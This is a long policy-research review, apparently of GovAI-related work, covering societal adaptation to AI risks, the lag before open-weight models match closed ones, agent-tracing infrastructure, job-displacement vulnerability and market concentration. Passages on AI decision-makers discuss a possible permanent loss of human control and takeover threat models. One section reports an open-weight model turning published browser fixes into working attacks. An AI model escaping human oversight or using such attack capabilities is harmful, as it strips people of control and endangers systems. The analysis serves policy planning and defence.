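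Bernardi and colleagues applied the framework to three threats to identify possible responses. They made no claim about how likely the threats were or how well the responses would work.

In the election example, someone uses AI to produce false news and imitations of real people, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false about a candidate, or about where and when to vote. The wider impact is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want, and a loss of trust in elections.

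Governments could deter election interference by making it a crime, and social media companies could require proof that an account holder is human. Voters could learn to be more skeptical, and cameras and editing software could attach records of where a picture came from. In extreme cases a government could rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after disputed or flawed votes.

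These measures can work against each other. If a campaign teaches people that any recording may be fake, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine one, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Rerunning an election also requires strong evidence, and it is much easier to show that officials mishandled ballots than to show how many people changed their vote because of a video.

The framework works better for attacks on critical infrastructure. AI could let a small terrorist group attack a power grid, and such a group may fear retaliation less than a state would. States have already attacked power grids without AI, for example by cutting off electricity in Ukrainian cities. Countries could cooperate to catch attackers, operators could use AI to find and fix flaws, and hospitals could install backup generators.

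In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a defender may have to find nearly every flaw before more investment makes attacks rare. A backup generator reduces the harm even from flaws that nobody has found, because it keeps a hospital's lights on during a blackout however the attack happened. It also works when a storm cuts the power, so the money isn't wasted if the attack never comes.

The example about AI decision-makers is harder to fit into the framework, because nobody has to intend any harm. Companies, ministries and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems faster or better. As the systems' work becomes harder to check, people may need other AI systems to check it. Bernardi and colleagues placed the initial harm at the point where AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. The impact could range from bad decisions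 to a permanent loss of human control.

They suggested that regulators could forbid automation in certain roles until the systems were shown to be trustworthy, as they do with new drugs. Some decisions could require a human, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. If an AI executive caused harm, an agency could remove it, much as antitrust authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers.

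That remedy assumes the agency still has the power to do so. It might work after one company gives an AI system too much authority, but not after the permanent loss of control that makes this threat so serious. Another suggested defense, research to make AI systems act as people intend, looks more like a development intervention than adaptation because it would change the systems themselves. The useful adaptations to this threat come early, while people can still refuse to hand over the decision.

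### Resilience as the capacity to keep adapting

A list of measures goes out of date as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues proposed a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

They called a society resilient if it can carry out this cycle well. By this definition, a country with few defenses against a particular threat could still be resilient if it could spot the threat and respond in time.

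The first step requires information from each stage of an AI system's development and use. Reports of very large training runs can indicate where new capabilities will probably appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, usage data show where people are relying on it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. In the second step, researchers have to consider what a measure would cost and how much it would interfere with beneficial uses. They may also need to invent a new measure, as car makers did with airbags.

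The third step often fails even when people know what to do. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues identified three obstacles: a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions, and poor coordination between countries. They cited the UK's AI Safety Institute, which by 2024 had not received the most advanced models before release. One reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes in several countries.

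The paper ends with nine recommendations. Three concern understanding: governments should fund work on measuring and predicting AI risks, give outsiders a role in assessing developers' high-stakes decisions, and set up incident reporting systems. Three concern practice: companies should release their most advanced systems in stages, educators and journalists should explain what AI can do, and governments should punish known harmful uses. The last three are more strategic: international cooperation, more money for adaptation, and AI that helps defenders.

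The list gives no costs or order of priority, so it would give a finance minister little help. It also includes staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues had classified as a diffusion intervention. They included it because it gives everyone else more time to adapt. Adaptation therefore depends partly on the controls it is meant to supplement, to a degree that varies with how long a new capability takes to spread.

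### How much time is there to prepare?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why a few companies usually reach a capability first. Heim was then at GovAI. In their model, a developer's spending *i* on computing power determines the performance *p* of its model:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

The function *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into computation, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts computation into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Reaching a given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can do it. But a given budget also buys better performance, so the companies that spend the most can move further ahead and discover the next capability first.

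Pilz and colleagues reported that the computation AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training a model to a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $620,000 four years later. The training cost of one image classifier fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

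If *h* is the time in which the cost halves, a developer with a smaller budget falls behind by:

lag = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(leader's budget / follower's budget)

At the image-recognition rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 43 months behind. Pilz and colleagues used the term "critical period" for the time between a harmful capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless people. During this period, governments could learn from the leading developers what capabilities to expect, and companies could use their better models to build defenses against weaker ones.

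For some dangers, society may not get this time to adapt. A specialized biological model may need far less computing power than a general one, so a dangerous capability could first appear outside the largest companies. A leading developer may also not notice what its model can do until users discover it. Some capabilities may favor attackers so strongly that having a better model doesn't help defenders enough.

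Most people don't need to train a model if somebody else publishes the weights of a good one. How soon they can get a new capability then depends on how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of capability. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

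Followers can catch up much sooner than the simple budget model suggests. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with under a tenth of the estimated training computation. At the rate algorithms improved in image recognition, better algorithms alone would have taken about two and a half years to produce that saving. The estimate of GPT-5's training computation is speculative, but followers seem to do more than wait for general progress to make training cheap enough. They may learn from the leaders' models or develop better methods of their own.

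The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as the Safety Institute is now called, has more specific evidence on cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier.

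The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considered the longer test weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. AISI also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still performed significantly below the latest closed models in July.

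Other estimates suggest a somewhat longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that applied to the general estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for planning, and a cautious planner would use the lower end.

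The current lag is short compared with the time a real defensive project takes. Bernardi and colleagues gave the AI Cyber Challenge as an example of early preparation. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded this competition to build AI systems that find and fix flaws in important software. It ran from August 2023 to August 2025, three to six times as long as the current lag. The organizers chose that schedule, so a company in a hurry might have moved faster. But the competition only produced tools, and hospitals and power companies would still have had to install them.

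Even a finished fix can reach users too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Firefox's developers had already published the corrected code, which can help an attacker locate the original flaw. The attacks worked against six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

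A few months may be enough to warn operators, fix known flaws and restrict access to sensitive systems, but it is not enough to design a new defense, pay for it and persuade thousands of organizations to use it. Work on such defenses has to begin before the most advanced closed model has the capability, so forecasting is more valuable than the measured lag alone would suggest.

### Infrastructure for AI agents

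GovAI is trying to build some defenses early through its work on AI agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks, such as booking travel or negotiating with a supplier's agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan (2025) argued that society will need shared systems outside the agents to influence how they deal with people and one another. The internet already has such infrastructure. HTTPS, for example, lets a browser check that it has reached the right website and encrypts what the two exchange, without changing the people who run websites.

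Chan identified three functions for agent infrastructure. Suppose an agent uses a stolen card to order $5,000 of equipment. Attribution would connect the order to the person or company behind the agent. Systems that shape interactions could require the agent to show it has permission to spend that much before the shop accepts the order. Systems that detect and remedy harm could flag the payment as suspicious and reverse it.

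These functions roughly match avoidance, defense and remedy. People are less likely to misuse an agent if others can trace it to them, and businesses can more easily trust one if they know who is responsible for it. The shop benefits from these systems whichever model the agent uses, so the systems could remain useful as models improve.

Tracing an AI agent to the customer responsible for it was still an unsolved problem in 2026. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing distinctive pieces of content, called "canaries", where an unknown agent will encounter them. The company that provides the agent can then search its records for the canary and identify the customer. In tests on real agents, simple word-based canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid them. Canaries based on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and an adversary that filtered out or altered the content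 made its own agent worse at its task.

The method works only if a company keeps records and is willing to search them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may not have such a provider. A bank or shop could respond by refusing any agent that cannot prove who is behind it. That would limit what anonymous agents could do, but it would also exclude people with good reasons for privacy, and it would achieve little if criminals could use another shop. Agent infrastructure therefore needs widespread adoption, and achieving that is one of the collective problems that adaptation is supposed to solve.

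### Harm nobody can undo, and costs nobody agreed to pay

Remedy can do little about the worst harms, because a government can compensate people for stolen money but can't bring back those who died in a pandemic. Avoidance and defense then have to stop almost every attempt, while wider access makes attempts more common. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, ten independent attempts carry a combined risk of about 1 percent, and a thousand carry about 63 percent. For harms like these, keeping the number of people with access small is very valuable, even for only a few years.

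Bernardi and colleagues recognized that some damage could become permanent if society responded too late. They gave the example of a major disruption to the labor market, which could cause economic hardship and instability much harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. This supports their argument for acting early and weakens the case for waiting to see what a new technology does.

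They were more worried that people would treat their paper as a reason to neglect limits on capabilities, and wrote that adaptation should not free developers to make risky decisions. This is a real danger because adaptation and limits on capabilities can partly replace each other. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents $15 million of expected harm. If other people's defenses cut that harm in half, the safeguard prevents only $7.5 million, and even a developer that would have to pay for all the harm has a reason to remove it. Society may be worse off if those defenses cost more than the safeguard did.

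A developer that pays for none of the harm has little financial reason to add the safeguard. In that case, better defenses may mainly affect politics, since voters who feel safer are less likely to demand regulation. Legal liability or mandatory testing would address this more directly than leaving hospitals unprotected.

A hospital that buys a generator and trains its staff is paying to protect itself from a risk that AI companies helped create. The small firms that Murphy and Stone described, with old software and few security staff, are among those least able to afford such protection. Bernardi and colleagues called on governments, philanthropists and private organizations to provide enough money for adaptation, but did not say how to divide the cost.

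A tax on AI companies could cover some of the cost. But a national tax would be hard to apply to a foreign developer that gives away its weights, and hospitals and small firms also benefit from cheap AI. There is a reasonable case for funding some defenses from general taxation, as countries do with fire services and flood barriers. The case is weaker for risks that a developer could have prevented at much lower cost.

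Gradual change creates a different problem, because the cycle cannot start until somebody notices a risk. An operator knows when a power station goes offline, but if banks let AI decide 5 percent more of their loan applications each year, no single year looks like an emergency, and an incident-reporting system may have nothing to record. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledged that AI's role in a harm can be much more indirect and unpredictable than smoking's.

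Competition makes this worse, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view would predict. A bank that keeps human reviewers may lose customers to a faster one, so even a bank that notices the problem has little power to stop it. Regulators could set limits in advance, for example by requiring a review once AI makes half of a certain kind of decision. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one, people may wait for a disaster before acting, and it may come too late or never happen in a recognizable form.

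### Restriction, resilience or a slower frontier

The strictest alternative to adaptation is to stop dangerous AI from spreading at all. Supporters of this approach would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and require strong safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed with them that AI could help terrorists with catastrophic attacks and that society isn't ready. But she thought permanent restrictions would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

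Toner's main point was that policies can target either the most advanced models or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. A rule about the most advanced models only has to cover the few developers that can build them, while a rule about a fixed capability has to cover more people every year as the cost falls. She asked readers to imagine that making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a tiny amount of uranium.

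Toner called the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Her buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, so it can start earlier than the lag between closed and open models. If experts can predict a capability a year before the first closed model has it, and open models follow four months after that model, defenders have 16 months instead of four. Predicting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying their wide release would lengthen the buffer. Toner supported both, so her disagreement with advocates of nonproliferation is partly about how long restrictions should last.

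The length of the buffer is also uncertain, Toner pointed out, because someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She thought that very fast progress could produce several threats at once and overwhelm any attempt to adapt. She also left AI takeover out of her argument, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. In this she was more cautious than Bernardi and colleagues, whose framework includes loss of control among its main examples.

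Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists skeptical of claims that superintelligence is imminent, went further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four kinds of resilience policy in their essay: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political ability to defend against attacks, supporting measures that are useful however AI develops, and adding some that make sense only if humans remain in control.

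*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, stresses the effort needed to restrict nuclear weapons, which has included international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those restrictions have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI has a partial equivalent in the large clusters of chips that developers use to train the most advanced models, but copying a finished model doesn't require such a cluster.

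Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they expect AI to transform society slowly. This argument works better for jobs than for attacks, since a criminal can use an open-weight model on the day it is released. Slow adoption could even make it harder to prepare for cyberattacks, because hospitals and small firms are also slow to adopt the technology that would protect them.

Some people in 2026 called for slowing AI development rather than trying to stop AI from spreading. Whether a slowdown would give defenders more time depends on who slows down. If every developer worked at half the current pace, a four-month lag between leaders and followers would become eight months. If only the leading companies paused for four months, the lag could disappear, unless the followers depend so heavily on the leaders' work that they would slow down too.

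A leading company could avoid this problem by continuing its research while delaying public release and giving defenders access first. That would allow more time to prepare for misuse, but it would not satisfy people who fear losing control of the models inside the company. They want a pause to allow time to learn how to make a more capable system safe before anyone builds it, and staff training or backup generators would not serve that purpose.

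In a slowdown, people would still have the model weights they had already downloaded, but hospitals and power companies would have more time to deal with those models before more capable ones arrived. A slowdown would help most if governments had already decided which defenses to build and who would pay for them.

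## How well US workers could adapt to losing jobs to AI

Among other remedies, Bernardi and colleagues considered compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI. How much help these workers need depends on how well they could manage without it, which Manning and Aguirre tried to measure for almost the whole US workforce. They found that people whose work AI can affect most are usually better placed than the average worker to change jobs, but about 6 million of them are not, mostly clerks and secretaries.

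### Measuring exposure

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect. Manning and Aguirre took their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), which Manning worked on at OpenAI. The study used 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could double a worker's productivity on each task. They labeled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, and E2 if it would also need additional software. The exposure of an occupation is then:

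exposure = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

A job with 20 tasks, four of them E1 and ten E2, has an exposure of (4 + 5)/20, or 45 percent. E2 tasks count for half because employers may build AI into only some of their software.

The results depend heavily on assumptions about software. The human raters found that only 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to language models alone. With other generative models and additional software, the figure rose to as much as 49 percent. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applied the scores to 7,894 publicly traded American companies. In the average company, 17 percent of tasks were directly exposed, rising to 47 percent with partial integration into software and 77 percent with full integration.

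Eloundou and colleagues' measure treats a tool that helps a worker the same as one that replaces her, and they did not try to predict which jobs would disappear. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers in the US Labor Market”* (Papanikolaou, 2025), a response to an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's study, gives two examples of why the difference between helping and replacing matters. Automatic switching took over all of a telephone operator's tasks, so demand for operators collapsed. But software that handles an economist's expense reports leaves her more time for research, and could even increase demand for economists.

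Other exposure measures can give different answers. According to the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), earlier measures of automation pointed to lower-paid, repetitive jobs, while newer ones point to analysts, administrators and managers. Anthropic (2026) combines the 2023 scores with data on how people use its models. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between occupations' predicted exposure and their use of AI, so the 2023 scores seem to be a partial guide to where AI is spreading. They are less informative about its effects, and the raters who produced them had GPT-4 in mind.

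### Savings, skills, location and age

Manning and Aguirre define adaptive capacity as workers' ability, if displaced, to change jobs with little loss of welfare. Their index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and has four components.

The first is net liquid wealth, which excludes homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt. Manning and Aguirre take the logarithm of each occupation's median, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. Savings help people pay their bills and search longer for a job, but the evidence that they lead to better-paid work is weak. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches but did not meaningfully raise later wages.

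Skill transferability measures how closely an occupation resembles the other jobs a worker might move to:

*T*<sub>i</sub> = Σ *E*<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub> (1 + *g*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ *E*<sub>j</sub> (1 + *g*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *E*<sub>j</sub> is employment in occupation *j*, and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the skills and activities of occupations *i* and *j*. *g*<sub>j</sub> comes from the government's projection of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. A nurse's score is therefore higher if large, growing occupations use similar skills. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which a 10-point increase in transferability was associated with earnings losses that were 1 to 4 percent smaller.

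Local job density is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in an occupation live. It counts all jobs, because a displaced clerk may have to change occupations. A Swedish study found that population density was among the best predictors of how much displaced workers lose in earnings.

The last component is the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. In American data, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new jobs than those aged 35 to 44.

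Manning and Aguirre first limit extreme values so that no single outlier dominates. Because the components are measured in different units (dollars, densities and percentages), they then convert each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age, average the four z-scores with equal weights, and rank the occupations by the result, giving larger occupations more weight. A final score of 14 means that the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of US workers.

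Secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive ones) have an exposure of 59 percent and an adaptive capacity score of 14. Financial and investment analysts have an exposure of 50 percent and a score of 99. The paper's main tables give only these overall scores, so the component values below are hypothetical but consistent with the published results.

| Component | Average worker (standard deviation) | Secretaries | z-score | Analysts | z-score |
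|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of median liquid wealth | 9.0 (1.5) | 8.5, or about $5,000 | −0.3 | 11.5, or about $100,000 | +1.7 |
| Skill transferability | 0.80 (0.05) | 0.785 | −0.3 | 0.845 | +0.9 |
| Log of local job density | 5.5 (0.5) | 5.4 | −0.2 | 6.15 | +1.3 |
| Share aged 55 or over, sign reversed | 23% (7.5) | 35% | −1.6 | 14% | +1.2 |
| **Average z-score** | | | **−0.6** | | **+1.3** |

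The correlations that Manning and Aguirre report between the four components imply that the average z-scores have a standard deviation of about 0.55. If these averages follow a bell curve, −0.6 is at about the 14th percentile and +1.3 is at about the 99th.

### The 6.1 million vulnerable workers

Manning and Aguirre call an occupation highly exposed if it is in the top quarter for exposure, at 46 percent or more. These occupations employ 37.1 million people, of whom 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 18.5 million would be above the median and 9.3 million in the bottom quarter.

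The overall correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.502. Wealth correlates most strongly with exposure (0.59), followed by job density (0.43) and skill transferability (0.23). The advantage of highly exposed workers therefore seems to come more from their savings and location than from transferable skills.

All 6.1 million vulnerable workers are in ten occupations. General office clerks (2.5 million) and the secretaries in the example (1.7 million) make up more than two thirds of the total, and medical secretaries add 831,000. About 5.2 million of the workers, or 86 percent, are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study for the Brookings Institution.

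The share of workers in these occupations is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, because universities and governments employ many clerical staff. But the differences are small. The share was between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in 90 percent of the 927 areas that Manning and Aguirre compared, so a program limited to a few hard-hit towns would miss most of these workers.

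Manning and Aguirre report a much lower figure, 3.3 million vulnerable workers, on the NBER's page for the study's chapter in a forthcoming book on transformative AI. That figure is based on 300 occupations that cover 91.9 percent of the workforce. The page does not explain the difference, but it probably carries the abstract of an earlier draft.

Wider coverage cannot explain the whole gap, because the number of highly exposed workers rose by only 2.4 million between the two versions, while the vulnerable group grew by 2.8 million. Some occupations must have moved into the vulnerable group, or Manning and Aguirre changed the cutoff. The total is sensitive to small changes in scores. Office clerks score 22, just below the cutoff of 25, and if they scored 26, the vulnerable group would shrink from 6.1 million to about 3.6 million. Clerical and administrative workers dominate the group in both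 versions, however.

### Averages, weights and many jobs disappearing at once

An occupation's score can be badly wrong for an individual. Manning and colleagues compare two computer network architects, who both get their occupation's score of 99. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked across several industries. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The younger architect would probably find work much more easily. Manning and Aguirre accept this limitation and suggest that future studies use data on individuals.

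Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency. Papanikolaou would have preferred weights based on how much each component helps displaced workers. The choice of weights could matter a lot for a particular occupation. In the hypothetical example, leaving out age would raise secretaries from 14 to about 36, well out of the bottom quarter. He also asked for a version that counted home equity, the main form of saving for many households. Manning and Aguirre leave it out because a displaced worker cannot easily spend it.

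Manning and Aguirre tried other measures of age and skills, other ways of combining the components, and a version without job density. The positive correlation persisted, and the vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. But they concede that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to these choices.

*An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), a replication by other researchers, replaced the commercial data on job density with public data and found a correlation of 0.474. This is good evidence that the calculation is reproducible, but it can't establish that the four components are the right ones, since the replication uses the same four.

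A high score also does not mean that a worker would cope well with losing a job. The index ranks workers against one another, so half the workforce would be above the median even if almost everyone coped badly. Professionals may have more to lose. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for high school dropouts, though another study found smaller losses among the more educated. Route Fifty's headline about Manning and Aguirre's study, that most workers at risk from AI "can transition", therefore overstates the evidence.

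The most serious problem arises if AI shrinks many occupations at once. A secretary's skills may transfer well to a receptionist's job, but that is little help if AI is replacing receptionists too. The transferability formula does not handle this well, because it measures the average similarity of other jobs and not how many there are. If employment in every occupation fell by 30 percent, everyone's transferability would stay the same, because the factor of 0.7 would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out.

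Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that most of the research behind their index concerns local layoffs in an otherwise stable economy. If many displaced clerks moved into child care, for example, child care workers could become vulnerable even though AI can do little of their work. Manning and colleagues write that the index may be most informative when displacement is relatively isolated, and that the supply of jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics if AI affects related occupations at the same time. The index is therefore least reliable when displacement is widespread, which is what worries people most.

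### Employment by mid-2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job loss across the economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

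The 19 percent gap is measured against less exposed peers, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment among those peers had grown from 100 to 110, employment among exposed workers would be at about 89, and part of the gap would be growth they missed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the gap among young workers has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025.

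Critics proposed other causes, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The timing fits both AI and interest rates. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and ChatGPT appeared in November. The difference between age groups does not settle the matter either, because employers who cut back for any reason may stop hiring beginners first. But the 2022 rise in interest rates is a less natural explanation for a gap that was still growing in 2026.

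Payroll records can also miss people who start working for themselves. If a young designer goes freelance because no company will hire her, she is working, but payroll records don't count her. Liya Palagashvili, a labor policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate committee that solo self-employment had risen disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations since early 2024. She said this pattern does not establish that AI caused the rise.

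The adaptive capacity index does not account well for these findings. It gives a higher score to occupations with fewer workers over 55, but the clearest change so far has affected people under 26. It also does not cover graduates who can't find a first job, because they have not been displaced. Manning and Aguirre noted that even modest wage losses early in a career can add up, and they tested versions of the index that included the share of workers under 25.

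But the index concerns what happens to workers after they lose a job, so the Stanford results do not refute it. To test the index, researchers would have to follow displaced workers from high-scoring and low-scoring occupations and compare how soon they found new jobs and how much those jobs paid.

### Better data and help that can expand

Much of GovAI's recent labor policy work aims to make such tests possible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025), which GovAI lists among Manning's publications, made four proposals for a planned AI research hub at the Department of Labor:

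- AI developers would share anonymized data on how people use their models.
- Payroll and hiring companies such as ADP and LinkedIn would share data on jobs and wages.
- The government would add questions about AI to its existing surveys.
- A voluntary committee of economists would analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

Researchers could combine the first two sources to see whether hiring falls in the occupations where AI use rises. The department has committed to creating the hub, but an official could not give FedScoop a launch date.

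In *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, which he submitted to the US government in his own name, Manning (2025) also wanted quarterly figures on which occupations people leave and which they enter. These would directly test the transferability measure by showing whether secretaries actually move into the jobs it rates as similar to theirs.

Manning also proposed three kinds of preparation. The Department of Labor could design "automation adjustment assistance" for workers in high-risk occupations, based partly on an earlier program for Americans whose jobs were affected by trade with China. Schools and public-private partnerships could help more workers use AI. Officials, companies and economists could also agree in advance how to measure disruption and how to respond at each level. For example, they might decide to extend unemployment benefits by six months if employment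 in a group of monitored occupations fell by 5 percent in a year.

A program limited to people who lost their jobs to AI would have to determine which layoffs AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do this reliably. The brief reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly support data collection and training. It also asks whether pilot programs, grants and tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies. Support triggered by job losses, whatever their cause, would not depend on identifying the layoffs AI caused, and would reduce the risk of expanding too slowly.

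Manning and colleagues suggest that governments could use adaptive capacity to decide where to collect data and who qualifies for help. The first use is more convincing. An agency short of money has good reason to collect data on office clerks and secretaries first. But eligibility based on occupation would help a secretary with large savings and exclude a web developer with none. A government processing an application can ask about the applicant's age and savings instead.

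### If there are few jobs to move to

Training and adjustment assistance work only if another job is available and lasts long enough. A $10,000 course that raises someone's pay by $4,000 a year takes two and a half years to pay for itself, so it won't recover its cost if AI takes over the new job after two. Besides better data, GovAI's brief therefore recommends stronger unemployment insurance and planning for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market.

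Korinek considered those scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which he wrote while holding a post at GovAI. He identified eight challenges: income distribution, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. The first two affect workers most directly, because wages may no longer support most people and education may no longer raise their earnings.

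Korinek and Megan Juelfs had examined the first of these problems in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). They asked how a planner who wanted to maximize total welfare would divide work and income as machines became more productive and human labor lost value. The planner would gradually phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Suppose a warehouse worker produces $40 of output a day but values his free time at $60. Total welfare is higher if he stays home, as long as he still receives an income.

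Many welfare systems require people with low earning power to work. Korinek and Juelfs argued that if wages fell far enough, preventing mass poverty would require either public benefits or widespread ownership of capital. People who enjoyed working could continue. They saw a case for encouraging work if it also supported social connections or political stability, but suspected that finding other ways to provide these would be better for society in the long run.

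A real government does not know how much each person likes their job. It could instead pay everyone an income and let them decide whether to work. People with low wages and unpleasant jobs would probably quit first. Paying this income while employers still needed most workers could create labor shortages and require high taxes, but if the government waited until wages had collapsed, many people would already have used up their savings.

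## Concentrated power in markets and states

Public benefits or shares in AI companies could replace lost wages only as long as the people in charge were willing to pay or could be forced to. Some GovAI researchers have approached this problem by asking whether a few firms will control the market for AI models, and others by asking whether democracy can last once governments no longer need their citizens' labor.

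The main texts were all published outside GovAI. Two researchers with GovAI posts published the work on markets elsewhere, Garfinkel wrote about democracy on his personal blog, and Dafoe contributed a chapter to an academic handbook.

### Why a few firms could take the market

A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that developers train once and can then adapt to many tasks. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable foundation models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. The Brookings Institution published the paper while Vipra was a GovAI fellow and Korinek was on GovAI's team.

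The argument starts from the same point as the 2018 agenda's prediction of global oligopolies, which is that training a model is expensive but each additional use costs little. If *F* is the cost of training, *c* the cost of each unit of use and *q* the quantity sold, then:

average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose training costs $100 million, and producing a million tokens (the fragments of words that language models write) costs $10. A firm that sells 1 trillion tokens has an average cost of $110 per million, while a firm that sells 100 trillion has an average cost of $11. The larger firm can charge $20 per million and make a good profit, but its smaller competitor would lose money at that price.

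A firm with a good model can also enter new businesses cheaply, because the same model can plan a holiday and check code. Newcomers need data, chips and skilled staff, all of which are scarce. Large technology companies already hold much of the world's private email, video and documents. Researchers like to work where computing power is plentiful, so a company without much of it has to pay them more.

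Korinek and Vipra then revised the paper as *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). The market had changed considerably, and they found "fierce competition" where they had earlier found a clear leader, but they still expected costs to push toward concentration. They listed GovAI as an affiliation in October 2024 but not in the version the NBER circulated a month later, where they only thank GovAI for Vipra's fellowship. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025.

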